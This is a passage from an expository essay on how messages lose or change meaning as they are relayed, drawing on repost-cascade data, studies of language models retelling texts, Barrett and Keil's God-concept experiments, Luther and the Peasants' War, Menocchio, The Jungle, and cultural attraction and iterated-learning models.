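The researchers then measured the average number of steps between any two people in each large cascade. If a celebrity posts a video and thousands of followers repost it, each follower is one step from the celebrity and two steps from any other follower, so the average is close to 2. If each person instead passes the video to a couple of friends, over many rounds, the average is much higher. Even for pictures and videos with 10,000 reposts or more, the median of these averages was below 3. These "viral" hits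 had mostly spread from one account with a very large audience, like a television broadcast.

Petitions spread more like word of mouth, with a median between 7 and 8, roughly what a branching tree three or four generations deep would produce. The researchers suspect that petitions have to spread this way because few large accounts broadcast them. This is somewhat encouraging for a source without a big audience, although petitions were by far the rarest of the four kinds of content.

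Later work on other material found similarly shallow cascades. *Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023) reports that in the median cascade of tweets about Ireland's abortion referendum, the longest chain of reposts was one step. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports a median distance of 2.05 for posts with more than 3,000 reposts on the Chinese network Weibo, which means they spread almost purely by broadcast.

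None of these records include private conversations at home, and the largest dataset is from the early 2010s. Social networks now rely much more on feeds that recommend posts by strangers, which widen a message's audience without anyone passing it on.

Long chains do exist. In their 2012 paper, Goel and colleagues mention an internet chain letter that people forwarded for hundreds of generations over more than ten years. They also describe surveys that pay respondents to recruit others, where the chains usually continue until the organisers stop them. A source with money could presumably pay people to spread its message in the same way, though paid recruiters may not care whether their recruits believe the message.

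### Adding up the relays

The relay formula in the flossing example used a single number, R, for the lasting changes that each lasting change brings about. The evidence above suggests splitting it in two. Let R now be the number of new people who hear the message from each person who has heard it, and let f be the share of the effect that survives each step. Count the effect on one direct recipient as 1. That person leads to R people who hear the message second-hand and change by f each, then to R² people who hear it third-hand and change by f² each, and so on:

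total effect per direct recipient = 1 + Rf + (Rf)² + … = 1 / (1 − Rf), as long as Rf is below 1

The number of people who hear the message, 1 / (1 − R) for each direct recipient, is larger than the total effect. With R = 0.5 and f = 0.6, that number is 2, but the total effect is 1.43.

| R | f | People who hear it | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.43 |
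| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 10 | 2.17 |

The first row uses the average cascade on Twitter, whose size of 1.3 corresponds to an R of 0.23. Relay then adds about 16% to the direct effect. This assumes that every repost reaches as large an audience as the original post did. That is wrong for a famous source, but the result may not be very different. If a broadcaster has a million followers and one in a thousand of them reposts a message to 200 followers of their own, the reposts add at most 200,000 people, so R is again about 0.2.

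R varies greatly between messages, and f can be above 1 if the person passing the message on is more persuasive than the source. For example, the dull leaflet about flossing persuaded 2 in 100 readers, and a friend who recommends flossing might easily do better. People who pass on a brilliant persuader's message will rarely be as persuasive as the source, so relaying it tends to increase its effect by a smaller proportion.

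When R is above 1, a message can reach everybody and still have a limited effect. If R = 1.5 and f = 0.6, the message would spread until nobody was left to tell, but Rf is 0.9, so its total effect would never exceed ten times the direct effect. For the effect to keep growing, each person would have to tell more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, others. A catchphrase that the whole country repeats may have a very high R but an f close to zero.

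### Second-hand political persuasion

Two experiments on American politics suggest different values for f. For *Through the Grapevine* (2019), the political scientist Taylor Carlson asked people to read a news article and write down what they would tell somebody else about it. Other participants then read either the article or one of these messages. Those who read a message learned significantly less, except when its writer shared their political outlook and knew more about politics. In that case, they learned as many facts as those who read the article.

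James Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain studied opinions instead of knowledge in *No Need to Watch* (2018). Some participants watched partisan media and then discussed the topic in small groups with people who hadn't watched. The discussions changed the opinions of those who hadn't watched, and the effect depended on whether the group was all of one party or mixed. Partisan channels have small audiences, but the researchers argue that studying only viewers may seriously understate the channels' influence.

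Both results can be true, because people can pass on opinions in conversation even when most of the facts are lost. That would fit the triclosan chains, and it would help a source that wants votes more than it would help one that wants voters to understand a policy. However, the discussion experiment shows only what happens once people talk about politics. Participants who have just watched a clip in a laboratory have an obvious subject for conversation, but if they had watched it at home, they might have talked to their colleagues about something else.

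An AI that persuades by presenting many facts could lose much of its effect when those facts aren't passed on. Someone who has just read 37 claims about housing policy will probably be able to repeat two or three of them to a friend. If that person argues about as well as the ordinary online workers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who had an effect of 4.7 points compared with the AI's 13, f would be about 0.36 at the first step. This guess is probably too high, because the online workers had been given the job of persuading somebody, whereas most people who change their minds about a housing policy don't start campaigning for it.

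### When AI systems do the retelling

AI systems now do some of the retelling. An assistant may summarise an article for someone who pastes the summary into an email, and another assistant may then condense the email for its recipient.

In an early test, reported in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023), Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had ChatGPT retell stories used in earlier studies of people. It favoured much the same content as people do, including negative details, threats and information that fitted gender stereotypes.

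In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models that were common at the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. At each step, the model received the previous text and one of three instructions: rephrase it without changing the meaning, take inspiration from it to write something new, or continue it. They tracked how toxic, positive, long and hard to read the texts were.

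To measure how strongly a chain pulled different texts towards the same value, they fitted a straight line:

value at the end = I + s × value at the start

If s is 0, all texts end at the same value wherever they start, and if s is close to 1, they keep most of their differences. The strength of the pull towards a shared value is therefore 1 − s, and that value is I / (1 − s). For example, if I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, a text that starts at 0 ends at 0.4 and one that starts at 1 ends at 0.6. Further chains would bring both closer to 0.5.

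The more freedom the instruction gave language models in passing on a text, the less the final text depended on the first one. This dependence was weakest when models continued the text, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they rephrased it. Toxicity disappeared within a few steps under every instruction, but a text's positivity survived rephrasing quite well. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them.

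A single step was a poor guide to later ones. In one comparison, texts from Mistral 7B were less toxic than those from Llama 3 8B at the first step, but much more toxic after nine steps. Testing how an assistant summarises one article may therefore reveal little about what a series of assistants would do to it.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and an instruction closer to how messages are passed on in everyday life. At each of 100 steps, they told the model to share the important parts of the text with the next AI agent. One text was a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers marked 26 facts, quotations and qualifications in the story and ran 100 separate chains from it.

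On average, about 9 of the 26 items survived, in a text of roughly 50 words. Nearly all the loss came in the first 20 steps, and after that the text hardly changed. By contrast, the people in the triclosan chains kept losing about a fifth of the remaining information at every step. The comparison is loose because the AI systems worked from a written text, while the people had to rely on memory.

The city's name survived in every chain. Quotations and cautious wording mostly vanished within one to three steps, so even a short series of assistants could remove them. After reading the final versions, 78% of readers could say how much the city would invest, but only 1% could identify the councilman who voted against the plan.

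Differences in tone flattened out as well:

- **Certainty.** Ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, with a spread of 4.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps the spread was 0.6 points, with every version close to 4.4. The cautious versions had become more confident and the overconfident ones less so.
- **Intensity.** A wildly emotional post about a new job fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale.
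- **Kinds of emotion.** Anger, anxiety and joy were still recognisable in about nine chains out of ten or more. Disgust survived in only 4%, and had usually turned into hope.
- **Viewpoints.** A text about data privacy that set out three perspectives kept, on average, fewer than one of them.

When four arguments about a policy appeared in the same text, the two that people tend to find stronger kept about 25% of their content as the text was passed on, while the two weaker ones kept 14%. When each argument was passed on alone, the stronger ones had little or no advantage. Arguments for and against the policies survived about equally well, so passing them on did not consistently favour one political side.

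These results suggest that passing messages through AI assistants would hurt some persuaders much more than others. A preacher who depends on outrage would lose a lot, while someone with one strong argument, a calm tone and a memorable sum of money would lose much less. People in the triclosan chains tended to do nearly the opposite, dropping reassurance faster than alarm. The same message could therefore become more frightening when friends pass it on, even if it would become blander when AI assistants do.

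The last step, when an AI passes the message to a person, could matter more than all the others. Anxiety was still recognisable in 96% of the relevant texts after 100 steps between AI agents. When the researchers then told the model to share the information with a human reader, the figure dropped to 27%, and more than half of the texts came across as hopeful. A warning might therefore pass through many AI systems largely intact but lose its urgency when a model passes it to a person.

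The researchers also had about 200 people in each study read the texts. Those who read the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for the relayed version, yet support for the renovation was about the same in both groups. This looks like another case in which a judgment survived after supporting facts were lost. But every participant read one of the two versions, so it is also possible that neither version persuaded anybody.

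Readers trusted the relayed versions of the passages about sweeteners more than the originals. Trust in the most assertive kind of text rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, and trust in the tentative kind rose from 3.6 to 4.3. Readers also found the relayed versions more convincing, but they were no more inclined to use artificial sweeteners.

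## How readers change the meaning of a text

Even when people copy a message word for word, each reader has to work out what the words mean. Suppose a widower's three children each receive an identical copy of his will, whose only instruction is "divide everything fairly". The son takes that to mean equal thirds. The elder daughter, who nursed their father for six years, thinks a fair division would give her the house. The younger daughter is in debt and thinks fairness depends on who needs the money.

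The words had several possible meanings. Each child settled on one, guided by their own needs and earlier ideas about fairness, probably without noticing that they had made a choice. Each then acted on that meaning, perhaps by calling a lawyer or changing the locks.

Readers change the meaning of every text to some degree. *Anthropomorphism in God concepts* (Westh, 2011) describes experiments in which a title greatly helped people remember a short passage, but only if they saw the title first. In another study, people who read about a wedding in an unfamiliar culture distorted the story to fit what they knew about weddings in their own.

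Readers who find the opposite meaning in a pamphlet can be worse for a persuader than readers who forget it, because they move away from the author's aim instead of returning to where they started. If a pamphlet moves six readers in ten by 10 points towards its aim and the other four by 10 points away from it, the average effect is only 2 points towards the aim, even though every copy reproduces the text exactly.

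### Stories about God

In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996), Barrett and Keil tested whether people use the beliefs they profess when they follow a story. Their participants were university students who belonged to several religions or, in many cases, were atheists or agnostics. The students answered questions about God on the assumption that God exists. Of 18 students, 17 said that God knows everything and can do several mental tasks at once. Three-quarters of those who answered a question about where God is said that God is everywhere, and nobody said that God is in one place at a time.

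The students also listened to eight stories of about 100 words. In one of them, a boy is trapped between rocks in a river and prays. God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, but before long God pushes a rock aside and frees him. After each story, the students heard a list of statements and had about two seconds to decide whether each had been in the story. One statement was that God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy. The story doesn't include that, but a listener who imagines God dealing with one thing at a time will assume it.

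The students were right about ordinary facts, such as whether the boy was swimming alone, 86.2% of the time. On the statements about God, where the correct answer was always "no", they were right only 38.8% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Poor memory doesn't explain the errors. In a second study, other students had the printed stories in front of them and as much time as they wanted. Barrett and Keil divided each student's accuracy on the statements about God by the same student's accuracy on ordinary facts, so that 100% would mean the student was equally good at both. They also changed the main character or prepared the readers in different ways:

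| Main character and preparation | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Superman | 46.1% |
| God, after an instruction to imagine God as "radically different from a human" | 55.9% |
| God, with no preparation | 62.2% |
| God, after rating statements about God's powers | 76.6% |
| Three invented beings with similar powers, with their descriptions at hand | 92.5% |

In a third study, 13 students rewrote four of the stories in their own words. Half of the 52 rewritten stories contained new details that made God more human. Several students wrote, for example, that a landing jet had stopped God from hearing two birds. Only two added details that made God less human.

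Barrett and Keil conclude that people have at least two ideas of God, one for discussing theology and another for following stories. Westh thinks the wording of the stories was much of the reason students pictured a human-like God. The word "though" makes sense in the story about the boy only if being busy far away would normally delay God, and "before long" reinforces that implication. On this view, the students were understanding the English well. The readers who did best had written descriptions beside them that suggested God was not human-like.

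In one test, Barrett and Keil replaced God with Uncomp, an imaginary supercomputer with sensors all over the earth, and kept nearly the same wording. Adjusted accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 45.1% for God in the original test, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. But Westh notes that students who had just answered questions about God's powers did almost as well as those who heard about Uncomp. Westh proposes repeating the experiment with the hints removed, and expects fewer errors, but still some.

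In both explanations, readers add something that the text doesn't state. A good editor could fix the problem if a stray "though" caused it, but could do much less about the picture of God that readers bring with them.

Later studies, mostly using other methods, support the idea that such a picture persists. A follow-up with Hindu participants, which Westh also discusses, found results similar to the original. In *The Embodied God*, Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019) asked practising Christians to judge quickly whether statements were true according to their theology. On some statements, theology conflicted with intuitions about people, such as the claim that God is at one church when He is not at others. In one experiment, 19 students correctly judged 90.0% of such statements about God's physical nature, compared with 94.9% where theology and intuition agreed. When the researchers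 replaced "God" with "my priest" in another experiment, people no longer did worse on these statements. The difference for God is much smaller than the one Barrett and Keil found, but these participants were believers whom the researchers had told to think about doctrine.

Practice doesn't seem to remove the conflict. The Psychonomic Society's *God is human-like* describes it in people who had been Christian believers for more than 80 years and in people who teach religion, though one of the groups behind that conclusion had only three members. In a review, Heiphetz and Lane (2016) likewise conclude that adults distinguish God's mind from human minds much more clearly when asked directly than in their implicit responses.

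This makes agreement a poor test of whether followers have absorbed a message. Even if nearly all of a source's followers say they accept a doctrine, some may still reason from a different idea in daily life.

### Luther and the peasants

In 1520, Martin Luther, the German theologian whose protests began the Reformation, published a short work on the freedom of a Christian. He opened it with the paradox that a Christian is both a perfectly free lord of all and a servant of all. By freedom he meant the freedom that faith gives the soul. According to Worms erleben, a website about the city of Worms, rebelling peasants later appealed to this work, and Luther felt badly misunderstood.

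The rebellion spread through much of southern and central Germany in 1524 and 1525. Its best-known programme was the Twelve Articles, which Sebastian Lotzer, a furrier and lay preacher, condensed from more than 300 local complaints. In *Grievances and Demands*, Lotzer argued in the third article that Christ had redeemed everyone with his blood, "the lowly as well as the great", and that people should therefore be free. The peasants expected their lords to release them from serfdom, "unless it should be shown from the gospel that we are serfs".

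Luther rejected that argument in *Against the Robbing and Murdering Hordes of Peasants* in May 1525, writing that "baptism does not make men free in body and property, but in soul". He called the peasants' use of the Gospel a lie and urged everyone who could to "smite, slay and stab" the rebels.

It is hard to say how far the peasants had misread Luther. Lotzer explicitly denied that they wanted to live without any authority, and he promised to withdraw any article that Scripture disproved. If Christ redeemed lord and serf alike, it is reasonable to ask how one can own the other. Luther could dismiss the question by separating the soul from the body, but a serf had little reason to do so, because serfdom was an obligation on his body and property.

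The peasants' needs also came before the text. Rahel Micklich's introduction to *Against the Bands of Peasants* (2025), an Oxford edition of Luther's pamphlet, cites the historian Gerd Schwerhoff's study of local complaints, which were mostly about serfdom, hunting and fishing rights, timber and dues. Strikingly few were about religion in the narrow sense, and religion mainly framed the others. bavarikon, a Bavarian cultural portal, similarly describes how the Articles invoked the Gospel as "divine right", which gave the peasants a standard above the lords' law.

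Only Luther could say with authority what he had meant, but answering in print took time. Lotzer finished the draft around 1 March, and 25 printings followed within weeks. Luther replied in late April with an *Admonition to Peace*. It still showed some sympathy for the peasants' cause, according to bavarikon's *Martin Luther, Ermahnung zum Frieden, Augsburg 1525*. Sattler College quotes his complaint that rulers "cheat and rob the common people", and adds that he blamed the unrest on false teachers, not his own doctrine. By then the revolt was violent. Luther preached against it on a journey through Thuringia, where crowds threatened and mocked him, and then wrote the second pamphlet. It was probably on sale by 10 May. On 15 May, the princes' armies killed between 5,000 and 7,000 peasants at Frankenhausen.

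A faster reply might not have helped, since the peasants had good reasons for preferring their reading. Luther's second pamphlet then changed meaning too. He had published it as a supplement to the *Admonition*, so that readers would first see him rebuke the lords. His opponents printed the supplement alone. Without changing a word, they made him look as if he had only ever wanted the peasants dead. Micklich quotes a judgment that no other publication harmed Luther's reputation as much.

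In *Luther on Peasants and Princes*, Kolb (2017) rejects the later story, which he traces to Friedrich Engels, that Luther first encouraged the peasants' revolt and then betrayed it. He also cites research showing that ordinary people in many places kept pressing for Luther's reforms in the 1530s and 1540s. So Luther's message kept a popular following after 1525, even though he had publicly rejected what many people had taken it to mean.

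### A miller and his books

Domenico Scandella, a miller in north-eastern Italy known as Menocchio, seems to have reached his reading largely by himself, whereas the peasants shared theirs with thousands of others. The historian Carlo Ginzburg reconstructed Menocchio's reading in *The Cheese and the Worms* (1976), using the records of his two heresy trials. Menocchio told the inquisitors that the world had formed out of chaos as cheese forms out of milk, and that angels had appeared in it like worms.

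Menocchio, a sixteenth-century Italian miller, read mostly fairly ordinary books. From Mandeville's *Travels*, a medieval account of largely imaginary journeys, he learned that different nations believe different things, and he concluded that the soul dies with the body. According to History Today's *‘The Cheese and the Worms’ by Carlo Ginzburg review*, he lived in a village that valued neighbourliness more than piety, and he took the idea that loving one's neighbour is a greater rule than loving God from a well-known religious poem.

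In a passage that Whiki's *Ginzburg 1980* reproduces, Ginzburg describes a "screen" that Menocchio unconsciously placed between himself and the page. The screen made some words stand out, hid others and stretched the meanings of words. Ginzburg believed it came from an old oral peasant culture that had left almost no written trace.

The origin of the screen is the weakest part of the argument. Levine and Vahed point out in *Ginzburg's Menocchio* that Ginzburg admitted he had not proved it. They suspect he overlooked a simpler source, a "most beautiful book" that Menocchio had praised and that may have been the Koran, available in Italian since 1547. That evidence is also thin, because it comes from a priest repeating what another man had told him. If they are right, Menocchio interpreted some of his books in the light of another book and village tradition mattered less, though an author can't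 foresee either influence.

The records are also a clerk's Latin version of frightened answers to hostile questions, so some of the strangeness may come from the court. We can't tell from one miller how common such readings were, and most people who read Mandeville presumably kept their belief in the soul.

### *The Jungle*

Americans responded to Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) in a way he hadn't intended. Sinclair wrote it to win them over to socialism. He spent about seven weeks among the workers of Chicago's meatpacking district, and the novel follows a Lithuanian immigrant whose family the industry destroys. The last chapters are largely socialist argument.

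The description of rotten and contaminated meat takes up only a small part of Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, but it was what horrified the public. President Theodore Roosevelt, who disliked Sinclair's politics, sent investigators to Chicago, and they confirmed much of what he had written about the plants. In June 1906 Roosevelt signed a meat inspection law and a general food and drug law. Sinclair complained that he had aimed at the public's heart and "by accident I hit it in the stomach".

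The book wasn't the only cause of the food law, since campaigners had been demanding one for years. But its effect on socialism is hard to find. The Socialist candidate, Eugene Debs, won about 3% of the presidential vote in 1904 and slightly less in 1908. Vote share is a crude measure, and some readers may have become socialists without changing it much.

Almost every reader of *The Jungle* must have known that Sinclair was a socialist. But most readers ate meat, and few worked in a packing plant. They could demand clean sausages without changing anything else about their lives or politics.

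### What clearer writing can prevent

Someone who misreads a text is wrong about what the author meant and would often accept a correction. The students who thought they had heard that God finished one prayer before starting on the next made this kind of mistake. Clear writing helps prevent it. Barrett and Keil almost eliminated the error by giving readers explicit descriptions of the invented beings, and the widower could have written "in equal shares". A source that can ask readers what they have understood, such as a chatbot, might also catch mistakes that no author would have foreseen.

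However, writing more clearly can lose a source support. If Luther had written in 1520 that serfs must remain serfs, peasants would have been less likely to misunderstand him, but fewer might have listened. Vague words such as "freedom" and "fairness" let people with different hopes support the same text. A source that says exactly what it means by them may find that few of its supporters wanted the same thing.

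In selective use, a reader can understand the whole text and still act on only part of it. Many readers of *The Jungle* acted on its account of contaminated meat but not on its case for socialism. Sinclair could have prevented this by leaving out the passages about meat, but those were the ones that made people talk about the book. A tighter argument that only socialism would make food safe might have persuaded a few more people, but anyone who thought government inspectors would be enough could still have supported inspection without socialism.

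Deliberate appropriation is the use of a text for a purpose that the user knows its author doesn't share. Luther's opponents did this when they printed his attack on the peasants without the *Admonition*. A clearer explanation couldn't have stopped them, because they already understood him. He could have made it more awkward for them by criticizing the lords and the peasants in a single text. They would then have had to cut passages that readers might know from other editions. Vivid writing probably makes appropriation easier, because a phrase like "smite, slay and stab" is useful to an author's enemies.

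Real cases can be hard to classify. Some peasants probably believed that Luther supported their demands, while others may have known that he didn't but thought he should, and both groups could have signed the same articles.

### Institutions that hold a meaning steady

Some religions have kept roughly the same official interpretation for centuries, and they have relied on teaching and enforcement as well as careful wording. Luther published a short catechism in 1529, after inspections of Saxon parishes showed how little people knew about their faith. It follows each commandment and article of the creed with the question "What does this mean?" and an answer to learn by heart. In the preface, he told pastors to choose one wording and keep to it year after year. He also wanted them to refuse communion to anyone who wouldn't learn it, and parents and employers to refuse such people food and drink.

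The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse calls this general pattern the doctrinal mode of religion. People hear the same teaching so often that they know it almost by heart and notice when somebody changes it. Leaders explain the official meaning and correct departures from it. This lets strangers who will never meet share the same doctrine. Whitehouse contrasts this mode with rare, emotionally intense rituals, after which participants tend to work out the meaning for themselves.

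A simple model shows why the correcting can never stop. Suppose that each month a share d of the people who hold the official interpretation drift away from it, and that teachers bring back a share c of those who have drifted. The numbers stop changing when as many people return as leave:

share holding the official interpretation = c / (c + d)

If 10% of the people who hold the original view drift from it each month (d) and the clergy win back 40% of those who hold another view (c), the share holding the original view settles at 80%. In a parish of 1,000, that means 200 people hold some other view at any time, and the clergy have to win back 80 of them every month to keep the share there. If the clergy win back only 5% a month, the share falls to a third. A better text would lower d, but as long as there is any drift, someone has to keep correcting it.

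The Church's treatment of Menocchio suggests how much effort enforcement can take. Levine and Vahed report that he had been airing his opinions for decades before the Inquisition arrested him in 1583. He formally gave them up after about seven months in custody and then spent another 20 months in prison. After his release he had to wear a garment marked with flaming crosses and stay in his village, but he went on talking. A second trial ended in 1599 with his execution, which the pope himself had pressed for. The Church needed guards, clerks, judges and informers to silence this one miller, and it didn't change his mind for long. The punishment may have done more to quieten his neighbours, but they could keep quiet without believing what the Church wanted them to.

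Whitehouse found in Papua New Guinea that repetition can bore followers, some of whom then break away to join something more exciting. People may also learn the repeated words better than their meaning. The historian Gerald Strauss studied reports of Lutheran parish inspections and concluded in *Luther's House of Learning* (1978) that after decades of catechism classes, many ordinary people still understood little of the doctrine. Other historians object that inspectors were looking for failures and that some regions did better. But Barrett and Keil's results make it plausible that a person could recite every answer correctly and still imagine God as a powerful man in one place.

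An author who writes a catechism needs other people to examine a whole country on it. They train and pay the teachers and decide which interpretations count as errors, usually long after the author has died, and this gives them influence over what the text means. Luther turned to the German princes, who organised church inspections and backed the pastors with the force of law. The princes thereby gained much of the control over the Church that the pope and his bishops had lost.

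## Why retold ideas drift towards familiar forms

When students in Barrett and Keil's study rewrote stories about God, the details they added made God more human far more often than less human. Forgetting alone would not produce such a one-sided pattern. People who forget part of a message often fill the gap, and if most of them fill it the same way, the message changes in a predictable direction as they pass it on.

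The anthropologist Dan Sperber developed this idea into a general account of culture, now called cultural attraction theory, in *Explaining Culture* (1996). The theory is meant to explain how stories and customs can last for centuries although people seldom copy them exactly. Sperber argues that many people rebuild an idea in the same way when they learn it, as those who retell Cinderella do. A cultural attractor is a form that their versions tend to move towards.

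*Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* (Morin, 2016) compares the drift towards familiar forms to a faulty photocopier that makes every copy a little darker than the original. Copying the copies eventually produces a black page. Every copy after that is perfect, so someone who saw only those copies would think the machine worked. In the same way, people may pass on a familiar idea accurately for generations even if they are not good at copying and would have changed almost any other idea.

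### What makes versions converge

Claidière and colleagues give the example of a child who learns the word "red" by hearing people apply it to a brick, a fox and a tomato. Her colour vision makes one shade stand out, and she takes that as typical red, rather than the first shade she saw or an average of them all. Other children see colours in much the same way, so they settle on nearly the same shade. Human colour vision doesn't make a shade of indigo stand out like this, so people's ideas of indigo vary more, unless they live somewhere with a lot of indigo-dyed cloth.

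Colour vision and the cloth are factors of attraction, which are causes that make people change an idea in the same direction. Some are psychological and others come from people's surroundings. Fishermen who hear about a new hook will adapt it to the fish in their own waters, so hooks in one bay come to resemble each other. One custom can also support another. Shamanism gives people a way to interpret hallucinations, and the hallucinations seem to confirm the shaman's powers.

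In *What are cultural attractors?*, Buskell (2017) separates the ways people rebuild an idea while learning it from their motives for using it. He illustrates motives with Morin's example of the Manchu haircut, a shaved head with a braid at the back, which spread through China because the Qing emperors made it compulsory on pain of death. He puts the physical environment in a separate category, since people can't write on clay tablets where there is no clay.

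An attractor can therefore be local, recent and man-made. Sperber also warned against treating it as a force, writing in a passage quoted by Buskell that an attractor "does not physically 'attract' anything". The word describes a pattern in how people change ideas, and the factors of attraction explain that pattern.

### A small matrix

Claidière and colleagues suggest a simple tool, the evolutionary causal matrix, for calculating where such changes lead. Each row shows how many new cases of each variant one existing case produces in the next period. Their example, which uses invented numbers, is the word "data" entering English from Latin. People pronounce it either "dar-ta", which sounds more Latin, or "day-ta", which fits English better.

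| | New "dar-ta" | New "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each "dar-ta" leads to | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" leads to | 0.1 | 5 |

Suppose 999 people in a thousand say "dar-ta" and one says "day-ta". In the next period:

"dar-ta": 999 × 5 + 1 × 0.1 = 4,995

"day-ta": 999 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 4,001

The share of "day-ta" has jumped from 0.1% to 44%. It goes on rising more slowly and settles at 86%.

Both pronunciations reproduce themselves equally well, with a 5 in each case. If people only copied what they heard, the other two numbers would be zero and "day-ta" would stay at one in a thousand. It spreads only because some people who hear "dar-ta" say "day-ta" themselves.

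Conversion towards the familiar form limits what a persuader who favours the unfamiliar one can achieve. Suppose Latin teachers campaign for "dar-ta" until each use of it leads to ten more uses of "dar-ta" instead of five, twice as many as "day-ta" produces of itself. "Dar-ta" would still settle at only 56%, because people would keep converting it into "day-ta".

When the conversion numbers in the matrix are close to zero, it describes ordinary selection between faithfully copied variants. Claidière and colleagues therefore regard selection as a special case of attraction.

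### Why a chain of learners returns to its starting beliefs

The matrix shows where a mixture of variants will settle, but only if someone supplies its numbers. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) derives that end point from how people learn. The paper is about how languages change, but its proof applies to beliefs of any kind.

A learner's prior is the probability they give to each possible belief before hearing a message. Bayes' rule updates these probabilities by weighting each one according to how likely that belief was to produce the message.

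Suppose a town is getting a bypass, which will either help the local shops or hurt them. Before anyone discusses it, everybody thinks there is a 30% chance that it will help. People who believe it will help tell a cheerful story about another town nine times in ten, and a gloomy one otherwise. People who believe it will hurt do the reverse. For someone who has just heard a cheerful story:

probability that it will help = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

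After a gloomy story the figure is 4.5%. Griffiths and Kalish first assume that learners "sample" a belief, meaning they adopt it with this probability. Of 100 people who hear a cheerful story, 79 will believe that the bypass will help and 21 that it will hurt. Each then tells a story to the next person.

If many such chains start with a firm believer in the bypass, 72% of the first listeners will believe that it will help, 55% of the second, 45% of the third and 30% of the tenth. If they start with an opponent, the figures are 12%, 19% and 24% for the first three listeners, and again 30% for the tenth. After enough retellings, the share of believers no longer depends on what the first speaker said and equals the probability that everyone gave the idea before the discussion began.

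To see why it stops there, imagine that 30% of a large group already believe that the bypass will help. The group will then tell cheerful and gloomy stories in exactly the proportions that listeners expect. Some listeners will become more hopeful and others less so, but these changes cancel out:

sum over all messages of P(belief | message) × P(message) = P(belief)

If a chain starts anywhere other than the prior, each listener applies the same prior again, while the first speaker's message influences the chain directly only once. Griffiths and Kalish show that the distance from the prior shrinks geometrically, and that the same result applies to the share of people who hold each belief in a large population.

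Clearer messages slow the drift but don't change where it ends. If people told a story that matched their belief 99 times in 100, 73% of the tenth listeners would still agree with the bypass's first supporter, but that share would eventually fall to 30% as the chains continued.

Many beliefs are matters of degree, such as how dangerous a chemical is. If the prior and the errors in the message both follow a bell curve, each listener on average moves a fixed share of the way from the prior's average to the message, as in the simulated conversations about triclosan. That share, w, is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the message's errors, so people with vague expectations who hear a precise message move further towards it. If the prior's average is 0 and w is 0.8, instead of the 0.45 in those simulations, a message that starts at 100 moves the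 first listener to 80, the second to 64, the third to 51 and the tenth to 11.

Taking a more extreme position is a poor way to counter this drift. A source that starts at 200 instead of 100 moves every listener twice as far, but after three retellings its message is back to about 100.

### What the result assumes

The proof depends on several conditions, and real conversations often break them:

- All learners share the same prior, and they learn and speak in the same way.
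- Each learns from one earlier person, or from a random member of a large population in which no belief makes its holders more likely to be copied.
- Learners know how beliefs lead to statements. They would notice, for example, that opponents of the bypass sometimes tell cheerful stories.
- Every belief can eventually give way to another. If believers never said anything that could lead a listener to the rival belief, the chain would stay where it began.
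- Nobody checks the belief against the world. Once the bypass opens, shopkeepers can look at their takings.

The result depends heavily on the further assumption that learners sample. Griffiths and Kalish also analyse learners who always choose whichever belief seems more probable. Suppose there are two beliefs, half of what people say fits both equally well, and 5% of statements are errors. The favoured belief then prevails about 95% of the time, whether the learners' prior for it is 51% or 94%, because a listener who hears something ambiguous will choose the favoured belief in either case.

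A society where almost everybody shares a belief may therefore have been only slightly inclined towards it. A persuader who sees such agreement could easily overestimate how strongly people would resist an alternative. Clear language would also help more here than it does with learners who sample. If only a tenth of statements were ambiguous, the favoured belief would prevail 76% of the time.

The prior need not be innate. Griffiths and Kalish include in it everything that makes a belief easier or harder to adopt, such as knowledge of other subjects and limits on memory. *Model 16*, an online tutorial on this kind of learning, also includes expectations that people acquire from their culture. An idea that one generation had to be taught can therefore become the familiar form that the next generation's retellings drift towards.

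### Evidence from laboratories and history

Griffiths, Kalish and Lewandowsky tested the prediction on people in *Theoretical and empirical evidence for the impact of inductive biases on cultural evolution* (2008). In one kind of experiment, participants learned from examples how one quantity depended on another, then gave their own answers for new values, which became the next participant's examples. In another kind, participants learned which items belonged to a category. In both, chains of participants that started with different information ended up with similar ideas.

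The relation between the two quantities usually ended up as a straight rising line, where more of one means more of the other. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* discusses this result and notes that people find such lines easier to learn than other relations. It also points out that simple relations may survive because people remember them better, or because people who have forgotten the examples just guess that the line goes up. A persuader could make an idea easier to remember, perhaps with a rhyme or a picture, but would still face this kind of guessing whenever someone's memory failed.

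Colour words let researchers compare laboratory results with real languages. Languages with only three colour words usually have one each for light, dark and reddish colours. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (2013), Xu, Dowman and Griffiths had people learn colour words in chains, with each person learning from the previous person's answers. The words came to divide up the colours in ways that resemble those of real languages.

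Little is at stake in a line on a graph or the meaning of a made-up word, so these experiments don't show whether the same thing happens to beliefs people act on. Miton, Claidière and Mercier studied a medical belief in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting* (2015). Western doctors drew blood from their patients for many centuries, usually without helping them. One explanation is prestige, since the most respected physicians of antiquity had recommended it.

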